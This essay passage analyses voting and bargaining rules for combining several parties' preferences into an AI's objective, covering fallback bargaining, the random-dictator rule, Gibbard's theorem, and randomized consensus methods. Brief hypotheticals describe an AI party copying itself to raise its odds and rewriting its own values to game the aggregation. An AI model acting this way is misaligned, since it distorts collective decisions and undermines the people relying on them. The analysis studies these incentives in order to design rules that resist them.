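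One remedy is to add the benchmark lottery to the list of options. At *d* = 0.2, every party ranks the lottery below its favourite but above D, so all three rules choose the lottery. At *d* = 0.8, every party ranks D above the lottery, so they choose D. In a similar variant of fallback bargaining, each party marks a point in its ranking below which it would prefer no agreement.

### How many parties must agree

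Yilmaz and Sertel (1999), in *The majoritarian compromise is majoritarian-optimal and subgame-perfect implementable*, show that with a majority quota, the rule never picks an option that a strict majority ranks last. It always picks one that some majority ranks in the better half of the list, and no other option would be better for some voters without being worse for others.

Bucklin voting and the majoritarian compromise do not give the minority the same protection. In the earlier example, 51 people rank the options harm, tolerate, favour and the other 49 rank them in reverse. Both rules choose harm because a majority ranks it first. Fallback bargaining chooses tolerate, which is in everyone's top two.

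Unanimity can also give too much power to one person. Suppose 99 people rank leaving everyone alone first, minor harm second and serious harm third, and one person has the opposite ranking. Minor harm is in everyone's top two, so fallback bargaining chooses it, and one person who wants to hurt others has made the outcome worse for the other 99.

Another problem with unanimity in large groups is that the rule may have to go down to last place, where every option has everyone's support and the rule decides nothing. This happens whenever each option is some party's last choice, as in the example without D. If billions of people chose from a short list, almost every option would probably be somebody's last choice. Merlin and colleagues give a formula for how far down the rankings a rule may have to go. With *m* options, *n* parties and a quota of *q*, some option is certain to reach the quota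 by place (*m*(*q* − 1) + *n*)/*n*, rounded down. With 12 options, three parties and a quota of two, that is fifth place. If the quota is unanimity and there are at least as many parties as options, it is last place.

The choice of quota can determine the result. Merlin and colleagues construct an election with 100 voters and six options in which plurality rule, the majoritarian compromise, a quota of 66 and unanimity each produce a different winner. None of these rules elects the option that beats every other head to head and also wins the Borda count.

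Frank and Peters compare the quotas by treating voters and options as points in a space, where a voter's distance from the winner measures how bad the result is for that voter. With a majority quota, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most five times that of the best option. The previous bound for the majoritarian compromise was 11. A quota of about 38% of the voters gives the lowest bound, about 4.24, while a quota of 90% gives a bound of 21. No non-random rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a bound below 3.

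These results support a low quota if the aim is to minimize the total distance between the outcome and what each party wants. But adding up distances again requires a common unit, and the total can be low even when the outcome is very far from what a few parties want, which unanimity is meant to prevent.

### Rules that count places depend on the list

Counting places down a ranking lets options that nobody would choose affect the result. *Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) discusses a choice between two equally priced apartments, one closer to work and the other near better schools. If one party cares only about the commute and the other only about the schools, fallback bargaining gives a tie. Then a third apartment becomes available, slightly further from work than the first and with slightly worse schools. The commuter ranks it second, ahead of the apartment near the good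 schools, and the other party ranks it last. The first apartment is now in both parties' top two, so it wins.

Individual shoppers behave the same way in experiments. De Clippel and Eliaz use fallback bargaining to model how one person weighs conflicting reasons, but they also describe the shoppers' behaviour as a departure from rational choice. A rule that predicts this behaviour may therefore be a poor way to set an AI's objective.

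In the running example, party 1 can exploit fallback bargaining by adding the same three variations on A that it used against the Borda count. Party 3 ranks A third and party 2 ranks it fourth, so every party ranks A fourth or higher. The variations push D down to fifth in party 1's ranking, so fallback bargaining chooses A, which is worth 0 to party 2. Bucklin voting and the majoritarian compromise resist this attack because parties 2 and 3 both still rank D second. Adding the benchmark lottery to the list does not protect fallback bargaining, because party 1 can still win by proposing a fourth variation.

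When options vary continuously, a party's ranking has no second or third place to count. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, replace an option's place with the share of options that a party considers no better than it. For two parties, the compromise is the option that makes the lower of their shares as high as possible. Suppose the parties are choosing how cautious an AI should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and one wants 0 while the other wants 100. If every part of the scale counts equally, the compromise is 50, which each party considers at least as good as half of the settings.

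Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure, the *multimatum*, that reaches this result without an arbitrator who knows what the parties want. The first party offers a set of settings. The second either picks one or makes a counteroffer at least as large, from which the first must pick. If the party that wants 0 offers only the settings from 0 to 40, the other can reply with 60 to 100, and the first can then do no better than 60. If it offers 0 to 50, the other cannot get anything better than 50. The size rule therefore gives the first party a reason to make a generous offer.

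But somebody has to decide how to measure size. If half the weight lies on settings above 90, perhaps because the designers distinguish more finely between very cautious systems, the compromise moves from 50 to 90. Echenique and Núñez prove that some choice of weights can make any option the compromise, as long as the option allows no Pareto improvement and gives neither party its best outcome. A party that controlled the weights could therefore get almost anything it wanted, and the result would still look even-handed.

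### Inventing a new option

The parties can also look for an option not yet on the list. In the example without D, they can do no better than a three-way tie, but if somebody thinks of D and *d* is 0.8, they all gain. Language models could help by drafting many proposals quickly.

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, model this kind of search. Each party has an ideal point in a space and prefers options closer to it. The space also contains a status quo. Each party starts as a coalition of one. A mediator then repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a point between them, closer to the larger one. In the simplest version, members join the new coalition if the proposal is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority. An earlier model by Edith Elkind and colleagues worked in much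 the same way but did not specify where the proposals came from.

Briman and colleagues tested the idea on simulated parties that had to agree on a sentence about dealing with global warming. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote an ideal sentence of at most 15 words for each party. Another program converted every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings would be close together. To merge two coalitions, GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences that combined their positions, and the mediator proposed the one closest to the weighted average of those positions.

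| How the mediator found a proposal | Average number of rounds to reach a majority |
|---|---|
| Best of ten combined sentences, three different prompts | 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 |
| One combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

The simulations used between 10 and 1,000 parties, and larger groups took longer. Briman and colleagues also tried a rule of coalition discipline, under which members could leave only if enough of their coalition approved. This rule left coalitions with sentences closer to their members' ideals. But when the parties also refused anything worse for them than the status quo, some runs had still not produced a majority after 10,000 rounds. This did not happen when the parties were sometimes willing to accept a worse proposal, or without the discipline rule.

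The comparison shows that the search works much better with a sensible mediator than with random proposals, but it is weak evidence that real people would accept the results. The model assumes that parties prefer whichever sentence is closer in the space of numbers, and the mediator uses the same distance to choose its proposals, so it does well partly by construction. The topic was also easy, because one sentence can recommend both planting trees and taxing carbon. When one party wants something banned and another wants it allowed, no sentence can give both what they want. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models could surely write better sentences, but they would not remove this kind of conflict.

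The stopping rule is a more serious problem for choosing an AI's objective. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to every party in the running example, and a mediator proposes B to parties 1 and 2. Both accept, because party 2 gets its favourite and party 1 gets 0.1 rather than 0. They are a majority, so the search ends, leaving party 3 with its worst option. Party 1 also does badly, since the benchmark lottery would have been worth 0.367 to it. A search for a compromise option would have to continue until every party preferred the proposal to the lottery, and there may be no such proposal.

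The mediator also needs to know each party's ideal point. Briman and colleagues assume that it does, and leave misreporting to future work. But averaging the parties' positions gives them a reason to exaggerate, just as it gave the dishonest chatbot rater one.

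## The random-dictator rule

The random-dictator rule draws one party at random and adopts its favourite option, so the parties have no reason to exaggerate. The economist Zeckhauser (1973) described it in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* as a draw from a revolving drum full of ballots. Each voter writes one name on a ballot, and the name on the drawn ballot wins. An option's chance of winning is therefore its share of the ballots. In the running example, D has no chance because nobody names it.

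The parties can also have unequal weights, as long as the weights add up to 1 and don't depend on what anyone reports. An option's chance is then the total weight of the parties that name it. Kira, for example, could weight each moral theory by the probability she gives it. The pork pie then gets 40%, the linguine 30% and the curry 10%. The other 20% belongs to the ban on pork, which has no single favourite because it permits both the linguine and the curry. A common way to break such a tie is to draw again and let the next party choose among the first one's favourites. If the theory that permits only the pie ranks the other two dishes equally, the linguine wins the tie three times in four. The final chances are 40% for the pie, 45% for the linguine and 15% for the curry.

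### Why honesty pays

A party's ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, in which case it alone decides the outcome. So each party should name the option it most prefers.

Zeckhauser checks this with arithmetic. Among *m* voters, someone who switches her vote from her favourite, A, to B moves a probability of 1/*m* from A to B. Her average utility changes by (*u*(B) − *u*(A))/*m*, which is negative. The rule is strategyproof because the switch doesn't change any other option's chance. Under plurality rule, party 2 could gain by voting for C instead of B, because its vote for C stopped A from winning. Under the draw, the same switch would move probability from B to C without lowering A's chance, and party 2's average utility would fall from 0.367 to 0.067. Party 2 doesn't need to know how the others vote to see that switching would lower its average utility.

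This protection applies to one party at a time. At *d* = 0.8, each party would get 0.8 instead of 0.367 if all three named D. But if the other two name D, party 1 does better by naming A, which gives it (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87. The same is true of parties 2 and 3, so without some way to commit each other to D, they all name their favourites and get 0.367. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off.

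### Gibbard's theorem

Another strategyproof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. If a party's false report changes the result, the party gets whichever of the two it likes less. In the running example, D wins whenever it is in the pair, which is half the time, and A, B and C each win one time in six. At *d* = 0.8, this rule is worth about 0.58 to every party, compared with 0.367 under the random-dictator rule.

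However, this rule can miss an option that everybody wants. Even if all the parties ranked A first, A would win only when the draw included it, which would happen half the time with four options and 2% of the time with 100.

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) considers rules that take a strict ranking of a finite list of options from each party, accept every combination of rankings, and return a lottery over the options. Such a rule is strategyproof if no party can raise its average utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind its ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either only one party's ballot counts or only two options, fixed in advance, can win.

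If the rule must also choose an option for certain whenever every party ranks it first, the only possibility with at least three options is the random-dictator rule, with some fixed set of weights. If the rule must treat all parties alike as well, the weights are equal. Gibbard credited the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with a version that assumes a little more, namely that an option never wins when there is another option that every party prefers. The theorem needs at least three options because majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two.

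The proof starts with a party that swaps two neighbouring options in its ranking. Suppose party 1's true ranking is A, D, B, C, and reporting D, A, B, C would raise the combined chance of A and D by one percentage point. If it valued A at 1, D at 0.999 and the other two near 0, it would gain by lying. If the swap lowered the combined chance instead, a party whose true ranking was D, A, B, C would gain from the opposite lie. So the combined chance must stay the same. The same argument applied to the top three options shows that the chances of B and C don't change either, so the swap can only move probability between A and D.

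Gibbard then showed that the amount it moves is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the party's own ranking and one that depends only on how each party orders A and D. When he added up the effects of many swaps, the first parts formed rules in which only one ballot counts, and the second parts formed votes between fixed pairs of options.

Unanimity leaves only rules that always choose one particular party's favourite. If a vote between A and B had any weight in the lottery over rules, A or B would sometimes win even when every party ranked C first, so such votes must have no weight. A rule that depends only on party 1's ballot must choose party 1's favourite when the other parties share that favourite. Since the other ballots don't affect the result, the rule must always choose party 1's favourite.

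Gibbard complained in 1973 that the draw leaves too much to chance, and in 1977 he called all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) showed that the complaint about chance is hard to meet, because any rule that respects unanimity and limits the role of chance in the way he defines is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

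In a survey of voting rules that use chance, the computer scientist Brandt considers Gibbard's result much more positive than the theorems about rules without chance. There is a good case for this, because a strategyproof choice among three or more options requires a permanent dictator if chance is excluded, whereas a draw with equal chances favours nobody in advance. Whether the draw is acceptable depends mostly on how much the parties lose by using it.

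### Reporting utilities instead of rankings

Rankings don't show whether *d* is 0.2 or 0.8, but even a rule that uses the parties' utilities can't choose D only when it is worth choosing and still be strategyproof. Aanund Hylland showed this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They assume that there are at least three options, and that each party has a single favourite and reports a utility between 0 and 1 for every option. Under these assumptions, the only strategyproof rule that respects a unanimous favourite is the random-dictator rule, which uses the reported utilities only to identify each party's favourite.

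Their proof begins with two parties. Suppose party 1's favourite is A, while party 2 values B at 1, A at 0.999 and everything else at 0.5 or less. If party 2 pretended that A was its favourite, the rule would have to choose A by unanimity, which is worth 0.999 to party 2. An honest report must be worth at least as much to it, so the options other than A and B can have a combined chance of at most 0.2%. Dutta and colleagues then show that the split between the two favourites must be the same whatever those favourites are, and that any probability on a compromise would give one of the parties a reason to lie.

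The argument relies on parties that find two options almost equally good. If every difference in utility must exceed some fixed minimum, other strategyproof rules exist, as Dutta and colleagues show with an example. But as the minimum shrinks towards zero, these rules approach the random-dictator rule.

Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, point out that Gibbard's definition is also demanding because a rule fails it if lying would benefit a party under even one set of utilities that fits the party's ranking. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, examines what becomes possible if some utilities never occur. One of his rules chooses an option for certain if all but *k* parties name it, and otherwise holds the usual draw. A party can't gain by lying under it if the drop in utility from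 its first choice to its second is at least *k* times the drop from its second to its last.

With three parties, *k* can only be 1, and in the running example the condition holds if *d* is at most 0.5. It fails at *d* = 0.8, because if party 2 named D and party 3 named C, party 1 would average 0.6 by naming A but get 0.8 for certain by also naming D. The condition is much stricter in large groups. A rule that guaranteed victory to any option that 90 out of 100 parties named would be safe only if each party valued its second choice at no more than 1/11 on a 0-to-1 scale.

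Lederer also proves that if the parties may be almost indifferent between their top two options, a strategyproof rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers the same alternative cannot guarantee any option a chance of being chosen much above its share of first places. With four or more options, no rule that meets the Condorcet criterion is strategyproof, even if every party has the same utility for its first choice, the same for its second, and so on. Restricting the utilities therefore helps least when each party likes D nearly as much as its favourite, which is when the parties lose most by leaving D out.

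Another possible way to avoid a random dictatorship is for the rule to return a shortlist and leave the final choice to a later procedure, as a hiring committee might. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan show in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) that this changes little. If the parties can hold different beliefs about which shortlisted option will win, the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is again a random dictatorship. If they all expect every shortlisted option to have the same chance, the rule may draw two parties instead of one and shortlist both favourites. In the running example, drawing a pair at random and then tossing a coin still gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. Karmokar and colleagues find a wider class of rules only when there are exactly three options and at least four parties.

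### Power in proportion to numbers

The draw gives each group influence in proportion to its size. If 51% of the parties want to harm the other 49%, the minority has a 49% chance of preventing it. Each vote adds the same amount to an option's chance of being chosen, so a vote for an unpopular option is not wasted.

A party can't gain by adding options, either. Three slight variations on A were enough for party 1 to win both the Borda count and fallback bargaining. Under the draw, party 1 still has a one-third chance of being the dictator, and the variations don't help it because parties 2 and 3 don't name them. For the same reason, adding an excellent compromise has no effect unless it becomes somebody's favourite.

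The rule also avoids comparing utilities between parties. If Dan multiplied all his utilities by ten, he would cast the same ballot. Moral theories that can only rank the options can be included on equal terms with those that measure how good each option is. A party facing a huge list of options needs to identify only its favourite.

But when power is proportional to numbers, the parties have a reason to increase their numbers. Suppose party 1 is an AI that makes seven copies of itself before the draw. Eight of the ten parties now name A, so A's chance rises from one third to 80%. Every extra copy raises A's chance, whereas under majority rule an extra copy matters only if it changes the result. Fixed weights would prevent this, provided the parties agreed on them beforehand and somebody could tell which parties were copies.

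### Efficiency before and after the draw

The main drawback of the rule is waste. At *d* = 0.8 it passes over D, although every party would be much better off with D than with the draw. The outcome is inefficient only when judged before the draw, because afterwards the selected option is some party's favourite and any change would make that party worse off. Zeckhauser imagines two people who dislike risk, have $10,000 each and must stake all of it on a coin toss. Afterwards one has $20,000 and the other nothing, and no change could help the loser without hurting the winner. Yet before the toss both would have preferred to keep their money.

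A rule is *efficient after the draw* if it never selects an option when there is another that every party prefers. It is *efficient before the draw* if the parties never all prefer another lottery, or a single certain option, to the lottery it produces. Economists call these *ex post* and *ex ante* efficiency. When no party has ties in its ranking, the random-dictator rule is always efficient after the draw but often not before it.

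Unequal weights don't solve this. Gibbard proved that with at least three options, a strategyproof rule that is always efficient before the draw must have a permanent dictator. Suppose, for example, three parties have equal chances in the draw. Party 1 values option X at 1, Y at 0.4 and Z at 0, while parties 2 and 3 value Z at 1, Y at 0.7 and X at 0. The draw is worth 0.33 to party 1 and 0.67 to each of the others, so all three would prefer a guaranteed Y. Gibbard constructs a case like this for any weights, unless one party has all the weight.

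The loss can be far larger in a big group. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same option second. The random-dictator rule would never choose that option. If the voters valued it at 0.9 and each other's favourites at 0, the draw would be worth 0.001 to each of them, 1/900 of the value of their shared second choice. In a population of billions, each person's chance of being the dictator would be negligible, so the draw's value to them would depend almost entirely on how much they liked strangers' favourites.

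The waste also depends on what the parties want. In the running example there is none at *d* = 0.2, because no other option or lottery is then better for all three parties. Three AI systems dividing 999 identical star systems would also lose nothing if each one's utility equalled the number it got, because each would value a one-third chance of all 999 as much as 333 for certain. Waste arises when the parties could all do well from the same option, or when each would prefer a guaranteed share to a chance at everything.

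### When there is only one draw

A group that makes many decisions by separate draws can expect the results to balance out. With three equal parties, the chance that a given party never gets its way is about 67% after one decision, 1.7% after ten and close to zero after 100. If the group uses a single draw to set an AI's permanent objective, two of the three parties will never get their way.

Zeckhauser accepts that a single decision about a limited matter may go entirely one group's way, since the losers may get what they want on something else. But if one decision settled everything at once, he would want the outcome to reflect the preferences of more than one person. Choosing the objective of an all-powerful AI would come very close to such a decision.

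The parties' utilities already reflect how much they dislike risk, so a permanent choice needs no extra penalty. If party 1 regards C as a catastrophe, it might value A at 1, B at 0.95 and C at 0. The draw is then worth 0.65 to party 1, which would accept any option worth more than that to avoid a one-in-three chance of C. The random-dictator rule does not use these numbers, so the chance of C stays at one third however terrible C would be for party 1.

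The rule gives every group, however small or hostile, a chance of getting its way that is at least equal to its share of the voters. If one person in 100 wants to hurt the other 99, there is a 1% chance that the AI will do so, whereas a majority vote would rule it out. Lederer cites a result by the economist Jean-Pierre Benoît which implies that every strategyproof rule has some chance of choosing an option that all but one of the voters rank last. Designers could remove harmful options before the draw, but they would need another way to decide which options are harmful.

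The parties can sometimes reduce the risk by dividing the decision into parts and holding a separate draw for each. If the three AI systems did this for the 999 star systems, each AI would almost certainly get between 280 and 390. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, separate draws are almost as good for it as an equal division, and its best strategy is still to name itself every time. This works because the star systems are separate and each AI cares only about how many it gets. A party that wanted some practice banned everywhere might see little value in a ban that covered a third of the galaxy.

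### If the AI can read its parties' values

The parties accept all this waste to remove the incentive to lie, which is worthwhile only if they would otherwise lie. A sufficiently advanced AI might not have to rely on their reports. If it could read human brains and other systems' source code, it would know whether *d* was 0.2 or 0.8 and could choose D only in the second case. It would then have no obvious need for a strategyproof rule, but it would still need a way to choose between several good compromises, because reading utilities accurately doesn't give them a common unit.

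That conclusion doesn't account for what the parties might do before their values are read. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that social choice theorists have concentrated on tactical voting and neglected other ways to manipulate the result. The people who design the system can count only their allies, ask loaded questions or gerrymander the way it combines values. Others can kill or forcibly assimilate their rivals. An AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive could create an incentive for murder, and perfect mind reading would not help, because the survivors really would hold the values it found. Baum notes that some influence on values is benign, such as teaching moral philosophy. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they can't derive it from combined values that the influence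 has already changed.

AI parties might also be able to change their own values. Suppose an AI reads every party's utilities perfectly, adds them up on a 0-to-1 scale and chooses the option with the highest total, tossing a coin if two options tie. At *d* = 0.4, D wins with 1.2 against 1.1 for each of the others, and party 1 gets 0.4. If party 1 rewrites itself beforehand to value D at only 0.2 and B at 0, the totals for D and B fall to 1.0, and A and C tie for first at 1.1. A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 by party 1's original values, so party 1 gains 0.1 by those values. The AI detects no lie because party 1 really holds the new values.

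The random-dictator rule removes this incentive too. If party 1 changed its own favourite, it would only reduce the chance of getting what it originally wanted. But the rule doesn't protect party 1 from manipulation by others, or give it a reason not to manipulate them. Converting party 2 to A would raise A's chance from one third to two thirds, and eliminating party 2 would raise it to one half. So a strategyproof rule removes the incentive for false reports and this kind of self-modification, but not for most of the manipulations Baum lists.

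The value of that protection depends on what the parties can do and when they learn of the rule. Kira's moral theories can't rewrite themselves to influence what she has for dinner. Most people would find it hard to change their own values on purpose, and an AI might be able to work out what values they held before anyone expected those values to matter. Mind reading could make a strategyproof rule unnecessary in these cases. It is a weaker substitute when AI systems negotiate a merger, because they would know about it in advance and might be able to edit themselves first.

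## Compromise with a random fallback

The random-dictator rule does not select D at *d* = 0.8 because each party does better by naming its own favourite, whatever the others do. The parties could avoid this waste by holding the random draw only if they fail to agree on something better. Heitzig and Simmons turned this idea into a voting method in *Some chance for consensus* (2010). Each party fills in two secret ballots. On the consensus ballot it names an option it would accept as a compromise, and on the fallback ballot it names its favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise the organizers draw one fallback ballot at random and adopt the option on it.

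### Why the fallback matters

Heitzig and Simmons describe ten people, six of whom favour the status quo and four a motion to change it. All ten like an amended version of the motion almost as much as their favourite. Suppose each gives their favourite a utility of 1, the amended motion 0.9 and the remaining option 0.

Groups that seek consensus often hold a majority vote if they can't reach it. The six then know that they can get the status quo by blocking the amended motion, and they do so because the status quo is worth 1 to them and the amended motion only 0.9. They would also block it if the status quo continued whenever talks failed. But if a random draw follows, blocking gives them a 60% chance of the status quo and a 40% chance of the unamended motion. That draw is worth 0.6 to the six and 0.4 to the other four, so all ten prefer the amended motion.

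In the running example at *d* = 0.8, the three parties can all write D on their consensus ballots and get 0.8 each. If party 1 wrote A instead, it would average 0.367 from the resulting draw. Under the plain random-dictator rule, party 1 could gain by naming A while the other two supported D, but here its refusal also cancels their support. At *d* = 0.2, every party prefers the draw and refuses D, so the result is the benchmark lottery. The outcome can differ between the two cases without anyone reporting a utility, because each party decides for itself whether D is better than the draw.

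### When agreement is stable

A party has no reason to lie on its fallback ballot, which matters only if the organizers draw it. But its best consensus ballot depends on what the others write on theirs. Gibbard's 1977 theorem suggests that this kind of dependence is unavoidable in any rule that respects unanimity and isn't a random dictatorship.

The parties can therefore get stuck with the draw even at *d* = 0.8. If each of them writes its own favourite on its consensus ballot, no party can create a consensus by changing its ballot alone.

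Heitzig and Simmons therefore assume that the parties can talk before they vote, and that groups of them can change their votes together. They call a voting plan a *very strong correlated equilibrium* if no group, including the whole body, can switch to another plan that is better for at least one member of the group and worse for none. Their theorem assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, and that each has a single favourite and names it on its fallback ballot. The parties' preferences over lotteries must also meet some mild conditions, which always hold if the parties rank lotteries by average utility.

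Heitzig and Simmons prove that when at least one compromise option exists, a plan is stable in this sense if and only if it meets two conditions. First, all the parties write the same option, and none of them would rather have the draw. They may use a shared random signal to decide which option to write, as long as no party prefers the draw to any option the signal might pick. Second, no option or lottery is a Pareto improvement on the result. At *d* = 0.8, the only stable plan is for everyone to write D.

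The theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable plan exists. Suppose *d* = 0.4 and the list also contains three options, each of which gives 0 to a different party and 0.9 to the other two. An equal draw among these three is worth 0.6 to everyone, so agreeing on D is not stable. Agreeing to follow a random signal isn't stable either, because the party that would get nothing would refuse once it saw the signal. The parties can solve the problem by adding the equal draw to the list and writing it on their consensus ballots.

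### One party can block

A larger problem is that any party can prevent an agreement. In the earlier example, 1,000 voters each have a different favourite, value their shared second choice at 0.9 and value each other's favourites at 0. If they all write the second choice on their consensus ballots, each gets 0.9. But if one voter instead values the second choice at 0, that voter does better by blocking it, because the random fallback gives a one-in-1,000 chance of the voter's own favourite. The expected value for each of the others then drops from 0.9 to 0.001.

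In large groups, such a voter will often exist. Heitzig and Simmons simulated elections in which voters and options were points in a space, and looked for the option that the most voters preferred to the benchmark lottery. With three options, its average support was between 58% and 77%, depending on how the voters were spread out and how much they disliked risk. With 24 options, it was between 78% and 100%. Having more options therefore makes it easier to find a widely supported compromise, but a rule that requires every vote will often end in the random draw.

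Copying is still a problem. If party 1 again makes seven copies of itself, the draw is worth 0.81 to it, so it will refuse D at *d* = 0.8. The draw is worth only 0.11 to party 2 and 0.18 to party 3, so party 1 could threaten to force the draw unless they accept a compromise much closer to A.

If there are several compromise options, the parties also have to agree on which one to write on their consensus ballots. In one of Heitzig and Simmons's variants, the parties also rate all the options. The organizers draw one consensus ballot, and the option on it wins if no party's ratings put it below the fallback lottery. Otherwise, they draw a fallback ballot. A party then does best to rate honestly, but it can manipulate the fallback ballot by naming a more extreme favourite than its real one. This can make the fallback look worse to the others and so get them to accept the compromise the party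 wants.

### The Nash lottery

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) traces this work to 2007, when Heitzig asked an email list which voting method would elect a good compromise instead of the majority's favourite, even if people voted strategically. It soon became clear that only methods involving chance could do so. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) analyses two of the resulting methods, both of which let a group agree on a compromise without everyone else's consent.

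The *Nash lottery* is adapted from methods for dividing resources fairly, and takes its name from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It works as follows:

1. Each party rates every option from 0 to 100.
2. For any lottery over the options, a computer works out each party's average rating and takes its logarithm.
3. The computer finds the lottery for which these logarithms have the highest total, and the organizers use it to draw the winner.

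If *p*ₓ is the chance of option *x* and *r*ᵢₓ is party *i*'s rating of it, the computer maximizes Σᵢ ln(Σₓ *p*ₓ*r*ᵢₓ). This is the same as maximizing the product of the parties' average ratings.

The logarithm protects minorities. Suppose seven parties give 100 to one option and 0 to another, and three parties do the reverse. A rule that maximized total ratings would always choose the first option. The Nash lottery instead maximizes 7 ln *p* + 3 ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first option's chance, and this is highest at *p* = 0.7. More generally, any group can guarantee an option a chance equal to the group's share of the parties by giving it 100 and everything else 0. Heitzig and colleagues prove that only the logarithm provides this guarantee.

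The logarithm also removes the need for a common unit. If a party multiplied all its ratings by ten, every lottery's total would rise by the same amount, so the same lottery would win. The zero point still matters, because adding ten to all of a party's ratings could change the result.

If the parties in the running example rate the options honestly, the Nash lottery always chooses D when *d* is above 0.367 and picks A, B or C with equal probability when *d* is below 0.367. It therefore chooses D at *d* = 0.45, where majority votes over lotteries produced a cycle.

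But a party can gain by rating dishonestly when the others are honest. At *d* = 0.8, if party 1 rated D at 0 and the others rated it honestly, the Nash lottery would give A a chance of about 35% and D about 65%, which is worth 0.87 to party 1 instead of 0.8. The others can guard against this by rating D only slightly above a third of their rating for their favourite. If party 1 then rated D at 0, the result would be the equal draw. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that a good compromise can win in this way when parties vote strategically, but they have proved it only for their other method.

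The calculation can also produce odd results. In an example from Heitzig and Simmons's *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, one voter rates three options 6, 0 and 2, and another rates them 0, 12 and 9. The Nash lottery gives the first option 25%, the second 0% and the third 75%. If the first voter raises her rating of the first option from 6 to 12, the first two options get 50% each. This doubles the chance of her favourite but also raises the chance of her least favourite from 0 to 50%.

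### MaxParC

*MaxParC*, short for "maximal partial consensus", uses conditional promises instead. Each party again rates the options from 0 to 100, but here a rating of 30 means "count me as approving this option if fewer than 30% of the parties don't approve it". A rating of 0 means never, and 100 means always. The organizers then take three steps:

1. For each option, they sort the ratings from lowest to highest.
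2. They find the first rating that is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That party and all the later ones approve the option.
3. They draw one ballot at random. Of the options which that party approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins. Higher average ratings break ties.

For example, suppose five parties rate an option 0, 10, 30, 50 and 90. The percentages of ballots before them are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Only the last rating is higher than its percentage, so one party approves. If the second party raises its rating from 10 to 25, above its percentage of 20, then it and the three parties after it all approve. Heitzig and colleagues took the idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of how people join protests and other collective action once enough others have.

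In the running example at *d* = 0.8, the parties should not rate D at 80. If parties 2 and 3 did, they would still approve D even if party 1 rated it at 0, because only a third of the parties would be withholding approval. A would then win a third of the time and D the rest, which is worth 0.87 to party 1. Rating D at 1 is safer for each party. All three then approve D and it wins for certain, but if any party drops its rating to 0, nobody approves D and the result is the benchmark lottery. At *d* = 0.2, each party should rate D at exactly 0, because an option that everyone rates even slightly above 0 can win outright.

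Unlike the two-ballot method, MaxParC can still help when one voter refuses to compromise. If all 1,000 voters rate their shared second choice at 1, up to nine of them can withdraw their support and the rest will still approve it. A single dissenter would therefore reduce that option's chance of winning only from 100% to 99.9%.

MaxParC can also support a compromise within part of a group. Suppose 55 of 100 parties want A, 25 want B and 20 want C, and none sees any value in the others' favourites. Option E is worth 0.9 to the supporters of A and B, and 0 to the supporters of C. Majority rule would choose A, while the random-dictator rule would give A a 55% chance, B 25% and C 20%. Under MaxParC, the supporters of A and B can rate E at 21, which gives E an 80% chance and leaves C with 20%. This raises the expected value for A's supporters from 0.55 under the random-dictator rule to 0.72, and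 for B's supporters from 0.25 to 0.72, while for C's supporters it stays at 0.20.

However, a rating of 21 means that if one of the 80 withdraws, the others stop approving E as well. They could rate E at 25 to allow for a few refusals, but then a supporter of B could gain slightly by withdrawing. E's chance would fall to 79% and B's would rise from 0 to 1%, which is worth 0.721 to that supporter instead of 0.72. Under MaxParC, each party can therefore choose to guard against free riders or against a few holdouts, but can't fully do both.

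Heitzig and colleagues prove that adding an option worth 0.8 to all 100 parties creates an equilibrium in which that option wins for certain and no faction or pair of factions could gain by voting differently. They treat each faction as a single player that knows the others' utilities. The equilibrium requires the full compromise to be worth at least as much to the supporters of A and B as their partial deal, E, which is worth 0.72 to them. If the full compromise were worth only 0.7, they would do better by agreeing on E and leaving the others out.

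### How the methods perform in simulations

Heitzig and colleagues tested ten voting methods on almost 3 million simulated decisions, with opinion polls before the vote. Some voters were honest, some followed simple rules of thumb and others voted strategically. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least-preferred option to 100% for their favourite.

Average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality, instant runoff, *approval voting* (voters approve as many options as they like) and *range voting* (the highest total rating wins). It was 61% under MaxParC, the Nash lottery and a simple Condorcet method, and 57% under the random-dictator rule and the two-ballot method. MaxParC closed less than half of the gap between the random-dictator rule and the best majority methods. The two-ballot method did no better on average than the random-dictator rule, which suggests that full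 agreement was rare.

| | MaxParC | Nash lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of the result (entropy), as a share of the random-dictator rule's | 56% | 77% |
| Average chance of the likeliest option | 69% | 56% |
| Decisions with a certain winner | 19% | 11% |

MaxParC relies on chance less than the Nash lottery does, but it still left something to chance in about four decisions out of five.

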